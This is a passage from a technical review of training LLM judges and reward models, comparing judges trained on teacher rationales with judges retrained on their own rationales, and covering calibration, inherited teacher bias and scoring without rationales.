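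A judge that samples its rationale can give the same response different scores on different runs. Let $m(x)$ be its average score over all the rationales it might write for input $x$, and $v(x)$ the variance of the score from one rationale to the next. If it averages the scores from $K$ independently sampled rationales, its expected squared error is

$$\left(m(x) - y^*\right)^2 + \frac{v(x)}{K}$$

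Averaging shrinks the random error, $v(x)/K$. It leaves the systematic error, $(m(x) - y^*)^2$, untouched.

Chiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge as $K$ increased. They measured the average correlation with gold scores over four test sets, and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. The standard judge, trained on GPT-4's rationales, improved as it averaged over more rationales. The retrained judge stayed about the same, but it did better with one rationale than the standard judge did with several. Its results also varied much less between seeds.

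The worked example suggests a reason, since its mismatched scorer gives its own rationale about three times the weight that the refitted scorer does. If all the noise in the rationale changed from sample to sample, it would add more than nine times as much variance to the mismatched judge's score as to the refitted judge's. Retraining should therefore make scores vary less between samples, leaving less noise for averaging to remove.

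The two judges also produce scores differently, which confounds the comparison. The standard judge samples a whole-number score as text, while the retrained judge outputs an average of the five possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Some of the noise removed by averaging the standard judge's scores may therefore have come from sampling the score, not the rationale.

Ankner and colleagues ran a similar test on judges already trained on their own critiques. They sampled up to 16 critiques per response and averaged the scores. On RewardBench, only the reasoning category improved, by at most 0.70 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.49 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Best-of-N win rates did not improve. Most of the error left in these judges must therefore be systematic.

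Averaging over more critiques sometimes lowered accuracy. Ankner and colleagues grouped the reasoning problems by the number of sentences in the responses, as a rough count of reasoning steps. Only problems with one- or two-sentence responses gained consistently from more critiques. For longer responses, accuracy fell once the number of critiques passed eight. The drop may be partly noise, but averaging can make a judge worse if it is wrong more often than right. For example, if each rationale has a 40% chance of leading to the correct verdict, a majority vote among nine independent rationales would be correct only 27% of the time.

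Prompted judges also vary a great deal between runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Llama 3.1 scored 0.265, DeepSeek-R1 0.507 and Qwen 3 0.563, all below the desired threshold of 0.8. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

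A judge with a systematic error repeats it on every run, so low variance does not make a judge accurate. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small judges score each response three times and analysed their self-consistency separately from their agreement with human ratings.

### Overconfident and extreme scores

In theory, a judge that treats its own rationale as if GPT-4 had written it will be overconfident in its score, and its scores will be too far from the average, as they were in the worked example. Researchers have measured overconfidence in many judges, but the evidence does not link this to reference rationales.

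One cause lies in writing a rationale at all. A judge's overall probability for a score is an average over the rationales it might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose half of the rationales a judge might write lead to a near-certain 2 and half to a near-certain 4. The judge appears almost certain on any single run, although its scores across runs are evenly split. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that score distributions are often sharper after written reasoning, which puts the mean score close to the most likely one. Removing the reasoning spread the distribution out and often improved performance. These were prompted judges, so the sharpening can occur without training on a teacher's rationales.

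Extreme scores may also depend on the model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen judges scored most solutions to research-level mathematics problems near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench using five measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) included both prompted and fine-tuned judges. It got better confidence estimates from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, than from asking the judge how confident it was or sampling several judgements. The activations therefore contain information about the judge's reliability that is missing from its stated confidence.

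The closest experiment to the mismatch used multiple-choice questions. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on rationales followed by answers, then measured the probability each model gave its chosen answer after writing its own rationale. They calculated the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Fine-tuning raised this error in seven of nine combinations of model and test set. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, the error rose from 8.4% to 12.4% for one model and from 11.6% to 17.6% for another. Accuracy rose slightly in all nine combinations.

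That is consistent with misplaced trust, but the evidence is weak. Each model trained on only 200 examples, and many of the changes were small. The model could answer the questions in those examples correctly before training, so the rationales may have been its own rather than a teacher's.

Models may also overrate their own text because it appears as their own message. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) showed models a question and a possible answer, either as the model's own message or as the user's, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The models were overconfident in answers that appeared as their own. A judge's rationale always appears as its own message, so the judge might be overconfident even after retraining. Comparing its calibration before and after retraining would show how much of the overconfidence comes from training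 on reference rationales.

### A wrong criterion, chosen early

Drift should be especially harmful when a judge starts on the wrong criterion. If its rationale opens with formatting, it is likely to stay on that topic, and the verdict may then depend on formatting.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge using the wrong criteria. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. They also noted that B omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred B, but for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". It did not check the length and matched none of the experts' four points. The larger o3 model matched three.

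To measure this more widely, Wang and colleagues split human explanations from the HelpSteer3 data into separate reasons and asked 19 models for their five most important reasons. A model's score is the share of human reasons it recovers, and each model reason can match only one human reason. Even the best models scored only about 0.4. o3-mini recovered almost 50% less than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate.

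Part of the shortfall comes from the measure. Some examples have seven human reasons, which five answers cannot cover, and a valid reason that the annotators overlooked receives no credit. The models also had not trained on reference rationales for the task. The results therefore establish that judges often use different criteria from people, but not that an early choice causes the later ones.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether a bad rationale misleads the verdict. The study trained small language models with rewards from prompted judges, and varied whether the judge wrote its critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Putting the verdict first produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was clearest with a weak judge of 3 billion parameters. In one comparison on science questions, the trained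 model scored 0.302 when the judge wrote its critique first, 0.346 when it gave its verdict first and 0.340 with no critique. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the same model scored 0.334 in either order.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weaker judge's verdict. In support of this, judges did nearly as well with no critique as they did when they gave the verdict first, and a critique cannot influence the verdict in either case. But putting the verdict first also made judges more likely to decide that a response met a criterion, and some of the benefit may have come from this leniency.

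By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' verdicts generally became less consistent with one another when the judges were asked not to explain them. On difficult cases, the consistency of Qwen3-30B, one of the weaker models, was 52% worse, while some of the strongest models stayed as consistent or improved. The two findings are compatible, because a rationale could make a weak judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

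Models can also recover from mistakes in their reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning as they solved problems. The models sometimes reached the correct answer anyway, without mentioning the mistake. If judges do the same, a wrong opening need not lead to a wrong verdict.

One could test the prediction directly by replacing the first sentence of a judge's rationale with one about an irrelevant criterion and letting the judge continue. Drift would account for any harm only if the harm were greater for a judge trained on reference rationales than for a retrained one. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses a related method. It keeps the texts fixed, changes cues unrelated to their quality, and measures whether the judge's rankings and explanations follow the cues. However, it changes what the judge is told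 about the texts rather than the judge's own earlier words.

### Invented faults

Training on reference rationales could teach a judge to report faults that it cannot detect. Four-fifths of the rationales in the Feedback Collection explain why a response fell short of full marks, and GPT-4 could name the flaws because it had written them. A judge that cannot detect those flaws still learns that most rationales criticise something specific. Its own rationales may then include criticisms that sound right for the topic but are false. A scorer trained on GPT-4's criticisms would take marks off for them.

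This is also a prediction, but researchers can test parts of it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) plants a known error in one of two answers, then has another model check whether the judge's rationale identifies it. A rationale fails if it names some other error or only says that the better answer is more accurate, so the measure does not separate invented errors from vagueness. Counting only invented errors would require responses with no faults.

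Li and colleagues compare judges' critiques with checklists of points that human annotators made. Their measure for each critique is

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching points, allowing for partial matches, $a$ is the number of points in the critique and $h$ is the number on the human checklist. A judge that makes five points and matches three of the annotators' four scores 0.67. If it adds five more that match nothing, the score drops to 0.43. The measure penalises padding a critique with made-up faults, but it penalises a genuine fault that the annotators missed just as heavily.

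*ACT as Human* (2025) reports false-alarm rates for a different task, in which multimodal models checked a dataset's labels for mistakes. The labels they wrongly flagged made up about 5% to 15% of the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of about 50,000 labelled pictures, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2,805 labels when it checked its own annotations. Flagging at random would have produced 4,866 false alarms. These critics were prompted rather than trained on reference rationales, so invented faults can occur without the mismatch, and it is unknown how many more the mismatch adds.

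### Verdicts that contradict their rationales

AI judges sometimes identify a student's key error and still give too many marks. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares AI judges with experts in grading students' mathematical work, reports this in two of its case studies. Because the judge had found the error, the paper attributes the excess marks to how the judge converts errors into marks.

A scorer that relies too heavily on the rationale should instead rarely contradict it, even when the rationale is wrong. A high rate of agreement between rationale and verdict is therefore poor evidence that a judge is free of exposure bias. Retraining might even lower that rate, because it pairs the judge's own rationales with gold scores, including rationales that argue for the wrong score, so the scorer learns to contradict some of them.

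Zhang and colleagues measured agreement by having a stronger model check whether each critique supported its verdict. Giving the verdict first produced more agreement in seven of eight settings. This is unsurprising, because a judge that has already given its verdict can write a critique to fit it. This agreement therefore doesn't show whether the critique influenced the verdict.

Training can also cause contradictions by damaging the rationales. Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge in the usual way, then continued training it only on score accuracy, not on writing rationales, and the rationales deteriorated. One praised the response and included a "[5]", then gave an overall score of 2. Another included "(Score 5)" partway through but ended with a 4. The scorer was still conditioning on the text, but the text no longer explained the score.

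### Errors inherited from the teacher

Some mistakes come from the reference rationales. A judge that reproduced its teacher's rationales and scores perfectly would have no exposure bias, but it would have all of the teacher's biases. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies one of these, a preference for the teacher's own responses.

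In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a judge on feedback and labels from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They tested it on pairs of responses from OffsetBias, a dataset built to expose judges' biases. GPT-4 had written the worse response in each pair, following instructions to include factual errors, wander off topic or leave the answer incomplete, and another model had written the better one. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B chose correctly 32.2% of the time, already well below the 50% expected by chance. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5-Turbo's output lowered this to 26.9%, and fine-tuning on GPT-4's output lowered it to 18.2%. Yet on ordinary pairs, from a set of human preferences collected by the website Chatbot Arena, the GPT-4-trained judge did slightly better than the GPT-3.5-Turbo-trained one, scoring 58.3% against 56.5%.

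The bias could come from the written feedback, or from the labels if GPT-4 had marked its own responses as better. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment using only examples where both teachers had chosen the same response. The judge trained on GPT-4's feedback still did worse, at 18.0% against 23.0%. The labels were now identical, so the difference must come from the feedback. On another training set, the Preference Collection, the figures were 24.7% and 32.0%. The gap there was slightly wider than before the filtering, so the labels may have contributed little.

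The feedback shows how a bias can pass from teacher to student. In one training example, GPT-4 gave credit for extensive citations and depth of reasoning, which are common in its own responses. In a test example, the trained judge rewarded vividness and depth of knowledge and overlooked that the response was off topic. The test does not fully isolate the influence of GPT-4's style, because a judge fooled by any polished but wrong answer would also fail it, so the difference between the two teachers is better evidence.

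Retraining a judge on its own rationales probably would not remove this bias, because the judge has already learned from GPT-4's feedback, and GPT-4 also supplied the labels. The swap test would not detect the bias either, since it compares the judge with those labels.

Liu and colleagues reduced the bias by changing the training data. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to help filter out doubtful labels and to rewrite GPT-4's feedback to concentrate on severe flaws. Accuracy on the OffsetBias pairs rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, still below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Filtering the labels alone gave 27.4%, and rewriting the feedback alone gave 33.5%.

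A related bias can arise when a judge evaluates models that learned from its output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how strongly judges favour such models. The average favouritism score was 23.6% when the judge and the training-data generator were the same model, 19.3% when the generator had learned from the judge and used the same instructions, and 8.9% when the two only belonged to the same model series.

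## Retraining the judge on rationales it wrote itself

The most direct remedy for misplaced trust is to train the scorer on rationales the judge wrote itself. Ankner et al. and Chiang et al. retrained judges this way, and in both experiments the retrained judge clearly outperformed one trained only on reference rationales. It is less certain that retrained judges outperform judges that write no rationale by enough to justify the extra computation.

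### The procedure

The two methods share the same steps:

1. Fine-tune a seed model, the language model that the developer starts from, on the reference rationales.
2. Have this first-stage judge write a rationale for every input in the training set.
3. Discard any score that the first-stage judge gave.
4. Attach the gold score to the judge's rationale instead.
5. Train the judge again on the new examples.

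Suppose a response has a gold score of 2, but the first-stage judge generates a rationale that describes it as clear and complete and gives it a 4. The new training example keeps that rationale and replaces the 4 with a 2. From many such examples, the scorer learns how often responses that the judge praises have high gold scores.

In symbols, the second stage minimises

$$L_2 = -\log p(\hat r \mid x) \;+\; \ell(y^*;\, x, \hat r)$$

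where $\ell$ is whatever loss the developer uses for the score. The only change from standard fine-tuning is that $\hat r$ takes the place of $r^*$. The second term now measures what the standard loss leaves out, the scorer's accuracy on the kind of rationale it will receive in use.

The first term keeps the judge writing as it did after the first stage, which is easier than imitating the original teacher. The retrained judge has the same architecture as the first-stage judge, so it can in principle reproduce that judge's distribution exactly, as Foster and colleagues' length-independent bound requires. The swap test is consistent with this, since the retrained judge scored equally well from its training rationales and from new ones.

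Some mismatch may remain, because the first-stage judge writes rationales for inputs it has already trained on, and these are probably more accurate than those it writes for new inputs. The scorer may therefore still learn to rely on rationales a little too much. A developer could avoid this, though neither team did, by splitting the training set in two, training a first-stage judge on each half and having each judge write rationales for the other half.

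The procedure roughly doubles the training time, since each of Chiang and colleagues' two stages took about 50 hours on a single graphics card. The judge writes new rationales only once, between the stages, whereas reinforcement learning samples new ones throughout training.

### Critique-out-Loud

Ankner and colleagues used preference data for training, so the gold label records which of two responses is better. The teacher, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, saw one response at a time when it wrote its critiques and was instructed not to give a numerical score. Because it did not see the label, its critiques are not hindsight rationales in the strict sense, although the same model had chosen the preferred responses. If training on these critiques harms a judge, the likely reason is therefore that the teacher is a better critic than the judge.

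Write $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the inputs containing the preferred and the rejected response, $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the critiques of each, and $s(x, r)$ for the number that the scorer outputs. The first loss trains the scorer to rank the preferred response higher:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x^+, r^+) - s(x^-, r^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2. The second loss trains the judge to write the critiques:

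$$L_{\text{crit}} = -\log p(r^+ \mid x^+) - \log p(r^- \mid x^-)$$

The first stage minimises $L_{\text{crit}}$ alone, on the teacher's critiques. The fine-tuned model then writes its own critiques of every response. Ankner and colleagues add a new scoring layer to this model and minimise $L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda L_{\text{crit}}$ on these critiques. They keep the critique loss so that the judge keeps its ability to write critiques while it learns to score. A search over three values gave $\lambda = 5/4$ for the judge with 8 billion parameters and $3/4$ for the one with 70 billion.

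To isolate the effect of the judge's own critiques, they trained another version with the same combined loss on the teacher's critiques instead. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 5.60 percentage points lower at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 points lower at 70 billion. When the judges picked the best of 16 responses, the win rate was 3.31 points lower at 8 billion and 1.56 points lower at 70 billion.

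Ankner and colleagues also trained judges that write no critique. Subtracting one set of differences from the other puts all three kinds of judge on the same scale. The table shows each judge's lead, in percentage points, over the same-size judge that writes no critique.

| Test | Parameters | Trained on the teacher's critiques | Trained on its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 8 billion | −0.95 | +4.65 |
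| RewardBench accuracy | 70 billion | +2.81 | +5.84 |
| Best-of-16 win rate | 8 billion | −1.47 | +1.84 |
| Best-of-16 win rate | 70 billion | −0.67 | +0.89 |

In three of the four comparisons, a judge that learned to score from the teacher's critiques did worse than one that wrote no critiques. This outcome was possible in the worked example. The deficits are small, though, and each judge had only two training runs.

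The smaller judge lost more from training on the teacher's critiques. This would be expected if the harm increases with the distance between judge and teacher, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The exception among RewardBench's four categories was Chat-Hard, a set of deliberately difficult pairs, where the 70-billion-parameter judge did not benefit from training on its own critiques. Ankner and colleagues do not explain why.

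The judge trained on its own critiques first went through a separate stage of training to write critiques. It is unclear whether the other version did too. If it went straight to the combined loss, some of the gap between them could come from the extra training.

### TRACT

Chiang and colleagues changed the loss as well as the rationales. They noted that cross-entropy, the usual loss $-\log p(y^* \mid x, r)$, ignores how far apart two scores are. If the gold score is 1, the loss depends only on the probability of a 1, so it is the same whether the remaining probability is on 2 or on 5.

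Their loss adds a squared error:

$$L = \lambda\Big(\sum_{y=1}^{5} y\; p(y \mid x, r) - y^*\Big)^2 \;-\; \log p(r, y^* \mid x)$$

The sum is the expected score. If the judge puts a probability of 0.5 on 3, 0.3 on 4 and 0.2 on 5, the expected score is 3.7, and a gold score of 4 gives a squared error of 0.09. The last term is the ordinary loss for generating the rationale and the score as text. In the first stage, $r$ is GPT-4's rationale, and in the second it is one that the first-stage judge wrote. When the trained judge is used, it writes a rationale and outputs the expected score. Chiang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 in most of their experiments, and most of the values they tried between 0.2 and 10 also gave better results than the standard judge.

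The expected score and its squared error come from *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which used them to predict numbers without written reasoning. The results below are for judges trained from Mistral-7B. Each is the average Pearson correlation with gold scores over four test sets.

| Rationales in training | Loss for the score | Score in use | Average correlation |
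|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | Written as text | 0.488 |
| None | Squared error | Expected score | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Written as text | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Expected score | Not tested |
| GPT-4's | Both | Expected score | 0.556 |
| Own | Cross-entropy | Written as text | 0.521 |
| Own | Cross-entropy | Expected score | 0.617 |
| Own | Both | Expected score | 0.650 |

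The cleanest comparison is between two judges that differed only in who wrote their training rationales. Both started from the same seed model and used the same loss and scoring method. The judge trained on its own rationales scored 0.650, compared with 0.556 for the judge trained on reference rationales, and it did better on all four test sets. Its lead was smallest on Feedback Bench, at 0.052, and largest on MT-Bench, at 0.156. Feedback Bench is the test set most like the training data, so the benefit was greater on less familiar material.

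With Llama-3.1-8B as the seed model, the full method scored 0.675 and the standard judge 0.574. Chiang and colleagues ran the comparison of rationales, which gave the gap of 0.094, only on Mistral-7B.

### Why a judge's own rationales seemed to hurt

With cross-entropy and scores written as text, the judge trained on its own rationales scored 0.521, while the one trained on GPT-4's scored 0.557. Chiang and colleagues conclude that a model's own rationales are harmful under cross-entropy and help only with their loss. Their table suggests a narrower conclusion, because a judge trained on the same kind of rationale, also with cross-entropy, scored 0.617 and differed from the 0.521 judge only in how it turned probabilities into a score. Most of the problem therefore seems to lie in the last step, when the judge samples its score as text.

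A likely reason is that a judge's own rationale predicts the gold score less accurately than GPT-4's does, so a scorer trained on it learns to spread its probability over several scores. Suppose this distribution is accurate and has variance $V$. Outputting its mean gives a mean squared error of $V$. Sampling a score from it gives $2V$, because the sampled score's variance adds to the gold score's.

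By a rough calculation, sampling the score could cancel the whole benefit of retraining. Retraining cut the squared error on the training set from about 0.40 to 0.20. If all of the remaining error came from spread in accurate probabilities, sampling would double it, back to about 0.40. The real penalty would be somewhat smaller, because Chiang and colleagues' sampling settings left out the least likely scores. A scorer trained on GPT-4's rationales puts nearly all its probability on one score, even when that score is wrong, so sampling adds little noise.

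Checking this explanation requires running the untested combination in the table, a judge that trains on GPT-4's rationales with cross-entropy and outputs the expected score. If that judge reached about 0.56, a judge's own rationales would be better under cross-entropy too, by about 0.06. If it reached about 0.62, a judge's own rationales would bring no benefit without the squared error.

The available hints conflict. Judges trained on GPT-4's rationales did no better with both the squared error and the expected score (0.556) than with neither (0.557), which supports the lower figure. But Lukasik and colleagues found that switching from written to expected scores reduced the error of models trained with cross-entropy in seven of eight cases. Those models predicted product ratings and sentence similarity without writing rationales, so the result may not apply to judges that write them.

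### Continuing from the first stage or starting again

The two methods start the second stage from different models. Ankner and colleagues continue training the first-stage model, and their judge succeeds. Chiang and colleagues go back to the seed model. When they continued from the first-stage judge instead, the average correlation fell from 0.650 to 0.515, below the 0.556 of a judge with no second stage.

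The fall below 0.556 comes mostly from Feedback Bench, where the material was familiar to the judge. The continued judge's correlation there was 0.674, against 0.879 for the judge with no second stage. On the other three test sets, the continued judge averaged 0.46, only slightly better than the other judge's 0.45 and far worse than the full method's 0.56.

Neither team explains why their results differ, so what follows is conjecture. One possible explanation is the new scoring layer. Ankner and colleagues add a separate output layer for scoring after the first stage, so that layer has never been trained to rely on the teacher's critiques. Chiang and colleagues' judge produces its score with the ordinary next-token layer, which the first stage has already trained on GPT-4's rationales. Further training of that judge has to undo its reliance on those rationales, a problem that starting from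 the seed model avoids.

The rationale loss may make this harder. When a model trains on text it has just written, the average gradient of the loss is zero at the start:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat r \sim p}\big[\nabla \log p(\hat r \mid x)\big] = \sum_{r} \nabla p(r \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The model already matches the text's distribution, so this term can only resist later changes. At first, almost all the pressure to change comes from the score. A new scoring layer can absorb some of it, but without one, it all falls on the weights that also write the rationale. Chiang and colleagues saw rationales deteriorate when they continued training a judge on score accuracy alone. Continuing from the first stage could cause similar but milder damage.

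Repeated exposure to the same data is another possible explanation. Chiang and colleagues pass over the data twice in each stage, so a judge trained through both stages is trained on every response and its gold score four times. It might memorise the scores instead of learning to evaluate responses. Ankner and colleagues got their best results with a single pass and a low learning rate. However, the first-stage judge had an error of 0.63 on its own training inputs, which suggests that it had not simply memorised their scores.

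Training Chiang and colleagues' first-stage judge further with a new scoring layer, or retraining Ankner and colleagues' judge from its base model, could separate these explanations. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) avoid the question by adding two small sets of weights to one language model, one for writing the rationale and the other for giving the rating. They train the first set with a teacher, then train the second on rationales the model wrote using the first. This second step cannot damage the writing because the first set of weights does not change.

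### Gold scores that contradict the rationale

Attaching the gold score to every rationale pairs some rationales with scores they do not support, perhaps two in five of the new examples in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. The scorer learns from these examples to give its rationales less weight, as the refitted scorer did in the worked example. Its scores become more accurate, but its rationales explain them less well. A user may read a favourable review followed by a low score and be unable to tell what lowered it.

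In one of Ankner and colleagues' examples, a judge scores correctly after writing a poor critique. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, and the answer is −2. One response makes a sign error and answers −1. The 8-billion-parameter judge missed the error. Its critique first described 2 and −1 as valid solutions, then stated that 2 does not satisfy the equation and that −1 is therefore the only valid one. Neither number satisfies it. Much of the critique was about the response's failure to explain the quadratic formula, which the judge also criticized in the correct response.

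Even so, the judge scored the wrong response −0.0149 and the correct one 0.0027. The scorer may have detected the error in the response itself or reacted to the slightly harsher tone of the critique. Either way, a user who read only the critique would not learn why the response is wrong.

The second stage can teach the scorer to give less weight to invented faults, but it also trains the judge to keep inventing them. The term $-\log p(\hat r \mid x)$ rewards the judge for reproducing a mistaken rationale as much as an accurate one.

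A judge that learned to discount its rationales entirely would be equivalent to one that writes none, except that it would use more compute and print explanations unrelated to its scores. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in judges generally, arguing that on subjective tasks, written reasoning often justifies a biased decision that it did not cause. To find out whether a retrained judge still uses its rationales, a developer could give it the rationale for a different response and measure how much the score changes.

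### Keeping only rationales that agree with the label

Another option is to remove the contradictions before training. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with Critic-RM, a method that needs no teacher. The seed model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes ten critiques of each response and scores the response from 1 to 10 with each critique. A pair of responses stays in the training set only if the preferred response has the higher average score.

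The same model then improves the surviving critiques. In one version it summarises the ten critiques of a response, and in the other it rates them and keeps the best two. Training takes two passes over the data. In the first, the model learns only to write critiques. During the second, the weight on the critique loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 while the weight on the preference loss rises from 0 to 0.9. Yu and colleagues chose this order because a model benefits from seeing many different critiques, but a scorer overfits if it trains on the same preferences for too long.

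The next four judges all trained on the same preference pairs. A judge that writes no critique scored 86.4% on RewardBench. Yu and colleagues' own version of Critique-out-Loud scored 87.6%, and Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with ranking. Averaging each critique-writing judge's scores over 32 critiques raised Critique-out-Loud to 88.5% and Critic-RM to 90.5% with summaries and 91.0% with ranking.

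Filtering is only one of several differences between Critic-RM and Critique-out-Loud, so the whole gap of two to three points cannot be attributed to it. In a separate, more informative test, Critic-RM did worse without filtering, especially on Chat-Hard. Yu and colleagues used only one seed model, so the benefit may not extend to weaker models that write less reliable critiques.

The benefit is somewhat surprising, because filtering brings back part of the original mismatch between training and use. Suppose a judge's critiques favour the better response in 80% of pairs. A scorer trained on all the pairs can learn that one critique in five is wrong and that strong evidence in the response should sometimes override the critique. If filtering leaves only critiques that agree with the label, training gives the scorer no reason to override them. In use, there is no label to filter by, so one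 critique in five still favours the worse response. Critic-RM filters by the average of ten critiques, so some individual critiques in its training data still disagree with the label, but fewer than in use. Training on summaries or top-rated critiques creates a similar mismatch, because they are better than the single critique that the judge writes in use.

Filtering may help anyway because it improves the rationales the judge writes. The judge learns to imitate only rationales from pairs that the seed model ranked correctly. Filtering may also remove pairs with a wrong label. If this explanation is right, a developer could get both benefits by using filtered rationales to train the judge's writing and unfiltered ones to train its scorer.

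Yu and colleagues' case studies suggest that Critic-RM's critiques give firmer verdicts. In one case, where the prompt asks for a description of a difficult decision, Critic-RM gave the preferred response 0.97 and the rejected one 0.07, while their version of Critique-out-Loud gave 0.46 and 0.66. Critic-RM's critique made two criticisms of the rejected response. The first, that it described solving a problem rather than making a decision, was correct. The second, that the story was hypothetical or fictional, applies just as well to the preferred response, since an AI never had the job described there either. A scorer that had learned to follow its critiques closely would give the rejected response a low score for both reasons.

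### Scoring without a rationale

A judge that writes no rationale cannot have exposure bias, because its score never depends on text it wrote. It also takes the least compute to train and run, so any method for repairing rationales should have to outperform it.

The most competitive version uses the expected score. Without a rationale, Chiang and colleagues' squared error becomes

$$\Big(\sum_{y} y\; p(y \mid x) - y^*\Big)^2$$

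Lukasik and colleagues proposed this loss under the name regression-aware fine-tuning. They proved that a model can have perfectly accurate probabilities and still make large errors if it outputs the most likely score. For instance, if 51% of reviewers would give a product 1 star and 49% would give it 5, the most likely score is 1, but the average is 2.96. In one of their experiments, a model with 2 billion parameters predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews of wireless products. Its RMSE was 0.70 when it trained with cross-entropy and wrote the rating as text, 0.67 when it output the expected score instead, and 0.47 when it also trained on the squared error.

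With the squared error and the expected score, Chiang and colleagues' judge reached a correlation of 0.623 without rationales, but only 0.556 when trained on GPT-4's rationales. The rationales thus made the judge worse, as the teacher's critiques did for Ankner and colleagues' smaller judge. When judges wrote their scores as text, however, GPT-4's rationales raised the correlation from 0.488 to 0.557. Comparison with a control that uses a poor scoring method can therefore make reference rationales look more useful than they are.

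Training on its own rationales put the judge ahead again, but only by 0.027 on Mistral-7B and 0.033 on Llama-3.1-8B. Both leads came almost entirely from the two smallest test sets, MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, which contain 320 responses each. The Mistral judge gained 0.072 on MT-Bench, and the Llama judge gained 0.109 on Vicuna Bench. Neither judge gained more than 0.01 on Feedback Bench or FLASK, which together contain 3,000 responses. This small improvement requires twice the training time, and the judge must write a full rationale for every score.

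Ghari and colleagues ran a similar comparison with human ratings as the gold scores. One judge gave only a rating, while the other first wrote a rationale in its teacher's style, assessing each response criterion by criterion. The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the scores.

| Task | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 0.246 | 0.464 |
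| Success of attempts to elicit harmful answers | 0.672 | 0.665 |
| Readers' ratings of books | 0.286 | 0.251 |
| Quality of generated images | 0.199 | 0.287 |

The largest gain was on summaries, the only task in which the judges trained on one kind of material (Reddit posts) and were tested on another (news articles). Rationales may help a judge apply what it has learned to unfamiliar inputs, though they also helped on images, where the training and test data came from the same set. The control may also have been unnecessarily weak, since it wrote its rating directly and did not train on the squared error. Ghari and colleagues then refined the rationales by reinforcement learning, and the resulting judge beat both earlier ones on all four tasks.

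The value of a rationale also depends on how much checking the task requires. In a set of case studies, *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helps judges on mathematics and code, where they have to verify intermediate steps, but adds little when the better response is obvious and can do harm by introducing irrelevant considerations. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, were clearly more accurate on RewardBench when they reasoned before answering. Neither study fine-tuned its judges on reference rationales, so both concern the value of reasoning without the mismatch that such training creates.

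A judge that scores directly, without writing a critique, may also rely more on superficial cues. Yu and colleagues noticed that in RewardBench's mathematics problems, people wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote most of the incorrect ones, and that the two marked their final answers differently. When they gave the incorrect solutions the same formatting as the correct ones, the judge without critiques fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the two versions of Critic-RM lost only 0.7 and 0.4 points.

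Some judges are trained to give only a score because there are too few reference rationales to train on. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a judge that rates critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. Experts had rated the critiques but rarely explained their ratings, and writing a reference rationale for each one would have taken them far longer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to output a single digit from 0 to 9 and used the expected value of that digit as the rating.

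They trained the model to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, which penalises a near miss less than a distant one and keeps the probability concentrated around one rating. They did not use the squared error on its own because a model can satisfy it in odd ways, such as putting equal probability on 0 and 1 to predict 0.5.

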